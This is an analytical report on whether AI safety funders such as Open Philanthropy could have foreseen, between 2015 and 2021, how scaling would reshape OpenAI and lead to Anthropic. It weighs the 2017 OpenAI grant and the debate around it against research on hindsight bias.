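# What AI safety funders could have known about scaling and the AI labs, 2015 to 2021

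## The early bets, and what it means to say that something was knowable

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident or misuse. In 2015 it was a small field with little money. Over the next six years a handful of wealthy donors changed that with the grants and investments this report calls the early bets. They first funded academics and small nonprofits, then put much larger sums into two organisations that were building AI themselves. They granted OpenAI $30 million in March 2017 and took a leading part in the $124 million that Anthropic raised in May 2021.

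OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab when it took the grant, and is now a company with one of the best-known consumer products in the world. Whether its funders should have expected a change like this depends on what they could have known, when they committed, about how far AI would improve with more computing power and how the labs would change as they grew. This question is narrower than whether the bets turned out well, and harder to answer fairly, because everyone who asks it already knows what happened.

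### The funders and what they paid for

The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. It became independent in June 2017, three months after the OpenAI grant. Good Ventures has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), so Open Philanthropy investigated the grants. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then directed more than $4 billion since 2014. The OpenAI grant was less than 1% of that total.

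The first money came from Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in January 2015 for research on safe and beneficial AI (CSER 2015). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit run by volunteers, was to distribute it. The institute received almost 300 proposals, and in July *And the winners are…* (Tegmark 2015) named 37 winning teams. Open Philanthropy had followed the competition closely and added $1,186,000 because it judged that the $6 million available for that round would leave good proposals unfunded. It also noticed that the winners somewhat under-represented deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks and was the basis of nearly all later progress in AI. It suspected that some strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped out because the grants were barely worth the effort of applying.

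The other two early recipients were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Center is an academic group led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and its founding grant dates from 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the theory of how to keep very capable AI systems under control. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy dates from the same month (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*).

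Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor and co-founder of Skype, led the 2021 investment in Anthropic. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others also invested (Anthropic, 2021).

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| Mid-2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute, for the same competition | $1,186,000 |
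| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years |
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million, as an investment |

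The OpenAI grant was more than four times the sum of the three Open Philanthropy grants above it in the table, and it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Outsiders noticed its size at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the size to surprise readers and justified it mainly by the influence that a partnership would bring. The Anthropic round differs from the grants because its investors own part of the company.

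A funder's decision can be judged only on evidence that existed by the decision date, the day the funder committed. Most dates in the table are those of an award or announcement, which usually comes later. Open Philanthropy, for example, told the Future of Life Institute around May 2015 that it planned to give at least $1 million, and fixed the exact sum in late June. For Anthropic, the decision date is no later than the announcement on 28 May 2021.

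### What happened afterwards

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. In training, the network makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats many times. The measure of error is called loss. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the loss on one word is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and 0.69 if it was 50%. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data, and it costs money for chips and electricity. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that gives a model's loss from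 its size, data or compute. Where such a law holds, a lab can predictably get a lower loss by spending more money, so how AI improves directly affects what sort of organisation a lab has to become.

Eight later developments are the ones that a careful funder might have wanted to anticipate:

- AI models improved steadily as developers gave them more compute, parameters and data.
- The leading labs came to need billions of dollars, most of it for computing.
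- OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, a "capped-profit" company with an upper limit on investors' returns.
- OpenAI published less and less about how its strongest models worked.
- From 2019 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and for computing.
- Staff who had worked on safety at OpenAI left and founded a rival, Anthropic.
- OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a research lab became the owner of a mass-market chatbot.
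- In October 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

All of this was wholly or mostly in the future in March 2017, but much of it had happened by May 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, formerly its vice president of safety and policy, had founded Anthropic and that at least nine colleagues had followed them. The for-profit arm, the Microsoft deal and the departures can therefore be used as evidence in judging the 2021 investment, but they are outcomes in relation to the 2017 grant.

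The developments are also connected. If progress takes ever more compute, costs rise, and a nonprofit that lives on donations then looks for investors, who want products and trade secrets. Being right about scale would therefore have helped a funder predict much of the rest of the list. A funder who was wrong about it would probably have missed several items at once, so eight misses would not be eight separate failures of judgement.

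### Judging with the ending known

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave the first clear experimental demonstration in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave a probability to each of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false.

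Students who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Students who were told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False reports had a similar effect. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who were not told an outcome. Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons over four events, and in every one, reporting an outcome raised the probability assigned to it. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points and the largest was 23.4. Unlikely outcomes had the largest relative increases. For example, the probability assigned to one possible outcome of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 rose from 11.2% to 30.6%.

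Fischhoff then tried to get people to set aside their knowledge of the ending. In a second experiment, he told 80 students the ending but asked them to answer as they would have without it. The gain shrank only to 9.2 points, and the difference from the first experiment could easily be chance. In a third, he asked 94 students who knew the ending to guess how students who didn't know it had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. Anyone who reviews a funder's decision years later faces a very similar task.

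Knowing the ending also changed how relevant the students thought particular facts were. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 if they had read no ending, 5.78 if they had read of a British victory and 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha one. Fischhoff had taken the idea partly from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whose *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examined why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States. Wohlstetter argued that there were warning signals, but that they lay in a mass of other information that pointed elsewhere. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote, but before it the same signal has several meanings. Fischhoff's later essay *Hindsight bias* describes how people blamed Kimmel, the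 Navy commander at Pearl Harbor, for missing signals that they could pick out only because they knew about the attack.

It is easy to make the same mistake when reading a young AI lab's statements. The sentences about needing more money and faster computers stand out today, but a reader in early 2017 had no obvious reason to give them more weight than the sentences about openness and shared benefits that appeared alongside them.

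Fischhoff conceded that learning an outcome can be a legitimate reason to revise an estimate, because it can teach something about how such events go. Attempts to repeat his work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, records one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though a pooled analysis gave a small shift of 0.12 in the expected direction. Both failures added the same extension, on symptoms of depression, so they may not be fully independent. The direction of the bias also has wide support outside these replications. Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes evidence from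 medicine, law and safety engineering, among other fields. The size of the bias varies with the people and the task, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting eleven points.

For the early bets, the most useful experiment is a legal one, because it asked people to judge a decision as well as a probability. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to half an hour of recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The students therefore had a simple rule to apply: the precaution was reasonable if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. (This is a version of a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under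 which a person is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.)

Some students heard the testimony as members of a planning committee, before any flood. Others heard practically the same testimony as jurors, after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. Twenty-four percent of the committee members wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of the jurors held that the city should have done so. The judge had warned half of the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways things might have gone differently. The warning made little difference, as 56% of the jurors who received it found against the city, compared with 58% of those who did not.

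The study has limits, some of which Kamin and Rachlinski point out. The students did not deliberate as a jury would, and a trial may push people towards assigning blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. The study also doesn't settle which group was right. The jurors may have seen too much danger, or the committee members too little, since people may underrate the risk of things that have not happened yet. But it does show that two groups with nearly the same evidence and the same explicit threshold reached opposite majority decisions.

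Hindsight bias is related to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when somebody made it. A person can show one without the other. For example, a critic who correctly accepts that a flood had only a 3% chance may still be wrong to call the city foolish because it flooded.

### Four questions for each development

Fischhoff's review concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, and that helping them to reconstruct the earlier point of view might have some. Kamin and Rachlinski likewise note that the successful attempts to reduce it made people write down reasons for other outcomes, where their own jurors only had to imagine them. A fixed set of questions, which one has to answer in order and from dated evidence, is a modest attempt at such a reconstruction:

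1. Did the evidence exist at the decision date?
2. Could this funder have reached it?
3. How probable did it make the development?
4. Would acting on it have changed the decision?

The test of dates rules out a surprising amount of evidence. In early 2018 OpenAI said publicly that it was looking for more funders because its next phase would need much more spending on staff and compute. This was almost a year after Open Philanthropy's grant, so the notice can't support criticism of that grant, even though in hindsight it seems to announce everything that followed. It was still good evidence for anyone weighing an investment in 2021.

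What a funder could have known depended on its access. Public knowledge is what anyone could have read or worked out from published sources by the decision date, while insider knowledge was available only to people in or close to a lab. Funders' access varied a great deal. Open Philanthropy had more than an ordinary member of the public because Dario Amodei had helped it screen the Future of Life Institute's applications in 2015, and by March 2017 two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. A donor about to give $30 million can also ask questions that a newspaper reader cannot. However, having a friend inside a lab does not prove that the friend passed anything on, or was free to.

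Probability is the hardest to settle, because funders seldom wrote any down. One exception is the 2016 Berkeley grant, for which Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The published case for the OpenAI grant has no such checkable forecast about the lab's legal form or its need for money, so anyone judging the grant later has to estimate the probabilities from the evidence on both sides. As of March 2017, OpenAI might have stayed a small nonprofit on its donors' money, run short and shrunk, or lost its best people to richer companies, and any probability given to the for-profit turn has to allow for these outcomes.

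It also matters what difference the knowledge would have made. A funder who foresees trouble can refuse, give less, pay in stages, attach conditions, or go ahead unchanged because the expected benefit still outweighs the trouble. Open Philanthropy's two grants to MIRI show a funder responding to evidence. In 2016 it gave $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. A year later an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* names that review as a main reason for the increase to $3.75 million, along with less worry that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. On balance, its technical advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the work, but it had become more confident that there was a real chance of great value, which was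 enough to justify the larger grant.

A development counts as foreseeable if the evidence available at the decision date made it probable enough that funders should have planned for it. The probability required depends on the stakes and the cost of precautions, and can be far below 50%.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a funder is considering a $20 million grant to a nonprofit AI lab and estimates a 30% chance that the lab will become for-profit within three years. (These numbers are invented.) If the lab becomes for-profit two years later, was the estimate wrong?

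The event alone cannot show whether the funder's estimate of 30% was wrong, since things given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A long record would be much stronger evidence. If the funder had given 30% to each of ten unrelated developments and eight of them had happened, the estimates would almost certainly be wrong, because true chances of 30% would produce eight or more only about once in 630 tries. A single event still provides some evidence. If a colleague had said 60%, and a judge began by trusting the two equally, the judge should now favour the colleague by two to one, because the event was twice as likely on the colleague's estimate. That leaves one chance in three that the funder's figure was the better one. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for having no systematic way to treat an outcome as evidence of the earlier probability.

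Now suppose that the funder could have attached a protective condition to the grant, under which payments stop if the lab changes its legal form and the lab must first submit the change to an independent review. The funder reckons that a for-profit turn would destroy $8 million of the grant's value and that the condition would save half of this. Lawyers and negotiation would cost $500,000. The expected saving is 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million, so the condition is worth its cost. In general, it is worth having whenever

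probability of the turn × saving if it happens > cost of the condition,

which is Learned Hand's formula again. Here the break-even probability is $500,000 divided by $4 million, or 12.5%. The funder ought to have asked for the condition while believing that the turn would probably never come, and that advice would have been equally sound if the lab had stayed a nonprofit for good.

The answer depends on more than the probability. If the lab's lawyers could restructure around the condition, so that it saved only $1 million, the expected saving would fall to $300,000 and the condition would not be worth asking for. The lab might also have other donors, and so a one in ten chance of refusing a grant with conditions. If the funder values the grant at $10 million more than the next best use of the money, that risk adds $1 million to the cost of asking. The total cost is then $1.5 million, and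 the saving is at most $1.2 million. Whether Open Philanthropy should have demanded better terms from OpenAI therefore depends as much on OpenAI's alternatives in 2017 as on anybody's foresight.

Hindsight bias does most of its harm near the break-even point, which here is 12.5%. At a true 30%, a reviewer whose estimate drifts upward by Fischhoff's average of eleven points arrives at 41% and still concludes that the funder should have asked for the condition. If the evidence at the decision date had supported only 5%, the funder would have been right to leave the condition out. The same drift would raise the reviewer's estimate to 16%, above break-even, and the reviewer would wrongly condemn the decision as careless.

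## The reasons Open Philanthropy gave for funding OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy published a page of about 1,700 words on why it was giving OpenAI $30 million. Critics and defenders of the grant still argue over the page's wording because it is the nearest thing to a dated record of what the funder believed. It is good evidence that Open Philanthropy held the reasons it lists, but only weak evidence that nobody there had other worries. The person who investigated the grant reviewed the page but did not write it. OpenAI's staff read it before publication, and a funder starting a partnership has reasons to keep its doubts about the partner private. Open Philanthropy also wrote that communicating its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult".

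### The terms

Open Philanthropy would pay the money in yearly instalments of $10 million as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky would share oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. Good Ventures gave the same terms in a short notice. Karnofsky planned to visit the lab about once a week and expected to press for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their designers intend), close study of the policy problems that AI might raise, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Open Philanthropy funded.

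OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. It let OpenAI decide how to spend the money and took a seat on OpenAI's board, though it could have funded only a safety team and stayed out of the rest of the lab's work.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the benefits of its partnership with OpenAI. It also wrote that it would expect general support alone to be beneficial. Defenders of the grant have since quoted the first statement, and critics have quoted the second.

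### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy argued that very few labs mattered. It wanted to be close to organisations outside universities and government that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, its term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These organisations also had to be advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and the London lab DeepMind fitted best. A third lab, Vicarious, might have qualified, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to be sure. Because Google owned DeepMind, a donor with $30 million could probably get a board seat at OpenAI but not at DeepMind.

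Open Philanthropy expected such labs to be essential for safety research, for making that research respectable, and for policy discussions if transformative AI came near. It thought this would be especially true if industry gained importance relative to academia as AI progressed. The guess about industry was a good one, since companies now build all the strongest models. However, Open Philanthropy gave no reason why industry might pull ahead. The cost of computing would have been an obvious candidate, and anyone who considered it would soon have had to ask how a nonprofit could pay for it.

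Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact, so it didn't need to believe that transformative AI would come this soon.

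Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, a 50% chance that OpenAI is then central to it, and a 1% chance that Open Philanthropy's influence turns a bad result into a good one. Multiplying these gives one chance in 2,000, so a $30 million grant is worth making if the good result is worth over $60 billion more than the bad one. That is a small difference for a second industrial revolution. Only the 10% comes from Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky put the chance at 10% or more in 2016, and the other two figures are invented. Doubling or halving the 10% would make little difference to the conclusion. The figure for influence matters much more, because it would be negative, and the whole product with it, if the money brought dangerous systems forward or gave OpenAI a reputation for safety that it didn't deserve.

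The third premise is that closeness to a lab is worth more than any single line of research. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away. It reasoned that working closely with OpenAI would help it understand and react to many possible situations, while a research project aimed at one scenario would be useful only if that scenario came about. This is sensible under deep uncertainty, but it makes the value of the grant depend on how long the closeness lasts. Open Philanthropy did not state how long Karnofsky would keep the seat or what would happen to it when the payments stopped. The premise also conflicts somewhat with the one about timing. If OpenAI became extraordinarily important, much richer parties would want a say in it too, and a donor who had given $30 million years earlier would find it harder to be heard.

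Finally, Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned" with itself, citing their attention to AI's effects on society and their concern about its risks. This was evidence of what the leaders believed and cared about in 2017, when there was little profit in acting otherwise. Open Philanthropy may have had better evidence from private contact, but readers could not tell from what it published how the same people would behave once a great deal of money was at stake.

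### The risks it named and the ones it left out

The only disagreement with OpenAI that Open Philanthropy described in any detail was about openness. When OpenAI launched, its leaders had stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a good strategy, but that it might also be a bad one, for instance if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. It knew the argument against openness well, since its sources include *Should AI Be Open?*, a critical essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. By 2017 it had seen newer material from OpenAI that was closer to its own view, and it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, though it said it would not be surprised by disagreements in the future.

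OpenAI later published less and less. A lab can keep its methods secret to protect the public or to protect its business, and Open Philanthropy discussed only the first motive. A funder worried mainly about too much openness could easily have taken the first signs that OpenAI was publishing less as good news.

The page does not mention the possibility that OpenAI would stop being a nonprofit, pressure from investors or customers, the danger that extra money might speed up a race between labs, or the conditions under which Open Philanthropy could withdraw. The payments and the planned informal reviews were annual, which would have made natural stopping points, but Open Philanthropy did not state whether it could withhold the second or third instalment. The grant agreement may have covered this.

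The first two omissions matter more for this grant than for an ordinary research grant. If a university laboratory changes its legal form after finishing a project, the funder still has the results. But Open Philanthropy was paying mainly for a place in OpenAI's governance, so a change in that governance could take away most of what it had paid for.

Open Philanthropy's failure to mention that the grant might speed up AI progress is harder to excuse, because it could have seen this risk without predicting OpenAI's future. It described most of the lab's work in 2017 as already being on advancing the state of the art. Karnofsky has since said that faster progress is, all else being equal, bad because it leaves less time to prepare, though he thinks OpenAI has done good things too. Open Philanthropy may have considered this in 2017 and judged the effect of $30 million too small to mention, but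 readers could not check that judgement.

### The funder's ties to the lab

Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of the page that its two advisers at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties could have made the funder much better informed than an outsider. A housemate who works at a lab can explain which results have surprised the researchers, whether the leaders listen to people who worry about safety, and whether money is running short. Much of this is never published. Open Philanthropy saw the informal relationships as an advantage and expected them to help the two organisations communicate.

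They could also have biased it. Open Philanthropy wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs rested "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI. Those two may well have been right, and honest, but researchers tend to think well of the place they have chosen to work. Friendship probably also affected the judgement of shared values, since people easily trust an organisation that their friends have joined. Karnofsky would also have found it awkward to insist on harsh terms, such as a right to stop payments, with the employer of two of his housemates.

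Karnofsky knew about this kind of problem. In a 2016 post, which a commenter quotes in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he named the three technical advisers he had talked to most about progress in AI, including Dario Amodei. He said they were close friends, relatively junior and not a representative sample of researchers, and he saw "risks in leaning too heavily on their thinking". As a partial check, Open Philanthropy discussed the OpenAI grant with several other organisations, including AI labs and safety groups. It did not publish what they said, or whether Karnofsky recused himself from any part of the decision.

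Open Philanthropy later lost the board seat it had paid for because of one of these ties. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic in 2017, but Open Philanthropy was relying on one person's seat and knew how closely he was connected to OpenAI's staff, so it could have asked who would take over if a conflict arose.

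### The review due in 2020

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three-year term, when it would consider renewing the grant. It wanted to know whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. It would also ask whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups, and how far Open Philanthropy still agreed with OpenAI's leaders. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

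In July 2022, more than two years after the grant's term ended, Magnuson (2022) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* Magnuson reported finding no review on Open Philanthropy's website or the forum, and nobody who answered could point to one. Open Philanthropy's database also listed no further grant to OpenAI. Magnuson guessed from this that the funder had not found OpenAI to be a positive force, but called the guess speculation.

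Neel Nanda replied with a different explanation, that another grant would have achieved less because OpenAI had become a capped-profit company in 2019 and had much better sources of money. Both explanations fit the facts, as does a third, that Open Philanthropy did not need to renew the grant because Karnofsky still sat on the board after the three years were up.

The lack of a published review makes the early bets harder to judge. By 2020 Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, had spent three years on OpenAI's board, one of them after the capped-profit company was created. A frank account from then would be the best evidence of what a well-placed funder knew before the Anthropic investment. The evidence available now is mostly the recollections of people who know how things turned out. Dustin Moskovitz has written that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged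 OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. Another participant in that discussion remembered hearing that the seat had led to positive changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret, but outsiders can't check this or Moskovitz's account.

### The charge that the mistake was obvious

Stephen Fowler made the harshest criticism of the grant in a short post in 2024. Fowler argued that OpenAI was plainly giving too little weight to safety compared with making its systems more capable, and that this had always been the default outcome because private companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power. Fowler also argued that decision-makers who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have no stake in getting them right, so nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any part in AI safety decisions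 again. When a critic summarized the claim as being that the grant was obviously bad on the evidence available in advance, Fowler accepted the summary.

Under questioning, Fowler added more specific complaints. The board seat had achieved little, as the board's failure to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown in November 2023. The partnership had let OpenAI look safer than it was and had probably drawn people to work there. The grant was also large for OpenAI at the time. Fowler said OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. That implies a total of about $32 million, so one instalment from Open Philanthropy would have covered nearly a third of the year's costs. The full $30 million could have run an organisation of MIRI's size for roughly a decade at its 2017 budget.

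Several people replied that Fowler had misdescribed the decision. They said that OpenAI was a nonprofit in March 2017 and that Open Philanthropy had paid for influence rather than for faster research. One of them also pointed out that betting markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out after the board dismissed him, and that if he had, the same critics might now be calling the board seat a success. This is a fair warning against outcome bias, although it only shows that the seat was not certain to fail.

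Fowler then argued, more convincingly, that donors should be exceptionally cautious about funding any group whose declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Such a group may one day be able to gain enormously by breaking its altruistic promises, and there are few ways to enforce those promises. A nonprofit charter doesn't remove that incentive. Open Philanthropy could have reasoned this way in 2017, because the argument doesn't depend on anything that happened after the decision. It is a stronger argument for attaching protective terms to the grant than for refusing to make it, and it falls well short of showing that the grant was *obviously* bad.

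Another reader asked where the written predictions were, if the failure was so predictable. One long-standing critic of trying to influence labs from the inside answered that they had been arguing publicly against it since 2018. Those arguments came too late to count against the OpenAI grant, but they were available to anyone weighing the Anthropic investment. The essay in Open Philanthropy's own list of sources was early enough, but its subject was openness. A proper test of Fowler's claim would need objections from before March 2017 that described how the prospect of profit could influence a nonprofit lab. It would also help to know how often nonprofits with commercially valuable research had changed their legal form. Fowler's general observation about companies and individuals is a poor substitute for that rate.

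Critics and defenders of the grant may both have paid too much attention to the $30 million. One defender thought that people who joined OpenAI for altruistic reasons had sped up AI progress by between six months and three years, and that the money had done very little by comparison. This was a guess with no published calculation behind it, and the same person doubted that the grant had caused most of these people to join. But if a funder's endorsement brings talented people to a lab, that effect should count against the grant, and Open Philanthropy's page doesn't list it.

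### What OpenAI would have done without the money

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has defended it by saying there was effectively zero chance that OpenAI would never have started without it. After reviewing communications from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run through its money faster, then raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier than 2019. Alternatively, its first donors might have given more.

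That last point is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had existed for more than a year when the grant came, but careful critics don't claim otherwise. One of them suggested that, without the grant, OpenAI would more realistically have carried on with less money or taken a worse deal from someone else, and so moved more slowly. OpenAI gave up a board seat to get the grant, which the critic argued would be strange if it had better options. Moskovitz replied that start-ups routinely give seats to their major early backers. As he remembered it, Altman's attitude had been that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join in, with "no worries if not".

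A second objection was that frontier research is unpredictable, so extra money buys more chances at the kind of breakthrough that attracts a very large investor. The objector compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. A lab that makes *n* draws has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one win. For a lab with no other money, a $30 million grant buys 30 draws and a 26% chance. For a lab that already has $100 million, the grant raises the chance from 63% to 73%. A lab with $1 billion already has a chance above 99.99%, so the grant makes almost no difference.

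On this model, the dispute depends on how much money OpenAI could have raised without the grant. Its founders and backers had announced up to $1 billion in pledges, and Moskovitz thought OpenAI could have used them if necessary. But they had no publicly known obligation to pay. Moskovitz also rejected the idea that raising money depended on one spectacular success. Without the grant, OpenAI would have needed to find another $30 million at whatever valuation it could get, and investors will pay for a good story and smaller milestones, as he had seen on the board of Vicarious. The urn model also leaves out time. A lab that can afford more draws each year should expect to find its winning ball sooner, even if it was almost certain to find one eventually, and the date matters a great deal to people worried about a race.

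If Moskovitz is right, the grant gave OpenAI some extra time as a nonprofit, which counts in the grant's favour. But he assumes that OpenAI was going to need outside investors and that $30 million could only delay this. He reached this view years later, so it can't show what Open Philanthropy believed in 2017, though he says he based it partly on communications from around 2016. If those included discussion of the lab's need for capital, then before committing the money Open Philanthropy had evidence that OpenAI might become a for-profit, and didn't mention this on its grant page.

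One could check Moskovitz's account against OpenAI's bank balance in March 2017, the share of pledges that donors had paid, any competing offers, and the messages he reread. This evidence would also show how strong Open Philanthropy's bargaining position was. If Altman didn't mind whether Open Philanthropy joined, it had little power to demand conditions, but asking for them would have carried little risk.

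### Poor forecasts and good decisions

In December 2025 the debate turned to whether Open Philanthropy's forecasts had made its decisions worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that as late as 2020 the funder's views centred on a median of about 30 years until AGI and at most a 10% chance of ruin from AGI. He believed that these views had controlled its funding, and invited insiders to show that anyone who expected AGI sooner or thought ruin more likely had been able to direct substantial money.

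Karnofsky answered in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He now gives more than 50% to transformative AI by about 2031, and he conceded that his earlier forecasts might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he denied that poor forecasts implied poor decisions. Forecasting takes a lot of work, he argued, so a sensible decision-maker does only as much as the decision requires. He compared this to a trader, who can decide whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge the position without an exact forecast of its price. In his view, a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had been quite enough to justify urgent action. Between 2016 and 2022 he had also spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He said the people with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted more money for alignment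 research and less work on policy, which he thinks would often have led to worse results.

The 2017 grant page supports Karnofsky on this point. Open Philanthropy justified its largest AI safety grant at the time by citing the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years, so short timelines influenced where its money went, whatever its median timeline was.

Yudkowsky had tried to rebut this defence in advance. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces, while someone else is calling people to the lifeboats, that there is a 10% chance of sinking within the week. He argued that even a correct small probability does harm if it makes others less alarmed. He told another defender that funders who think disaster is distant and unlikely, and pay for research "just in case", tend to get papers that do more harm than good, because researchers know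 implicitly what their funder wants to hear. When Owen Cotton-Barratt described Open Philanthropy's reports as earnest attempts to work things out in public, Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest. But he thought Open Philanthropy had not realised how hard it was to keep beliefs about AI free of what "plays well with our funders and friends". That remark was aimed at the funder's forecasts, but it applies at least as well to the OpenAI grant, since people from Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were living together in 2017.

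Karnofsky's general point is right, since a city that misjudged the chance of a flood could still be right to hire the drawbridge operator. But his defence is mostly about when powerful AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy's grant was well protected against errors about timing, because a board seat would be useful whether AI came in five years or thirty. It was much less protected against errors about what OpenAI would become. To use Karnofsky's own comparison, a trader who declines to forecast a price is supposed to hedge against it, and the published terms include no hedge against a change in the lab.

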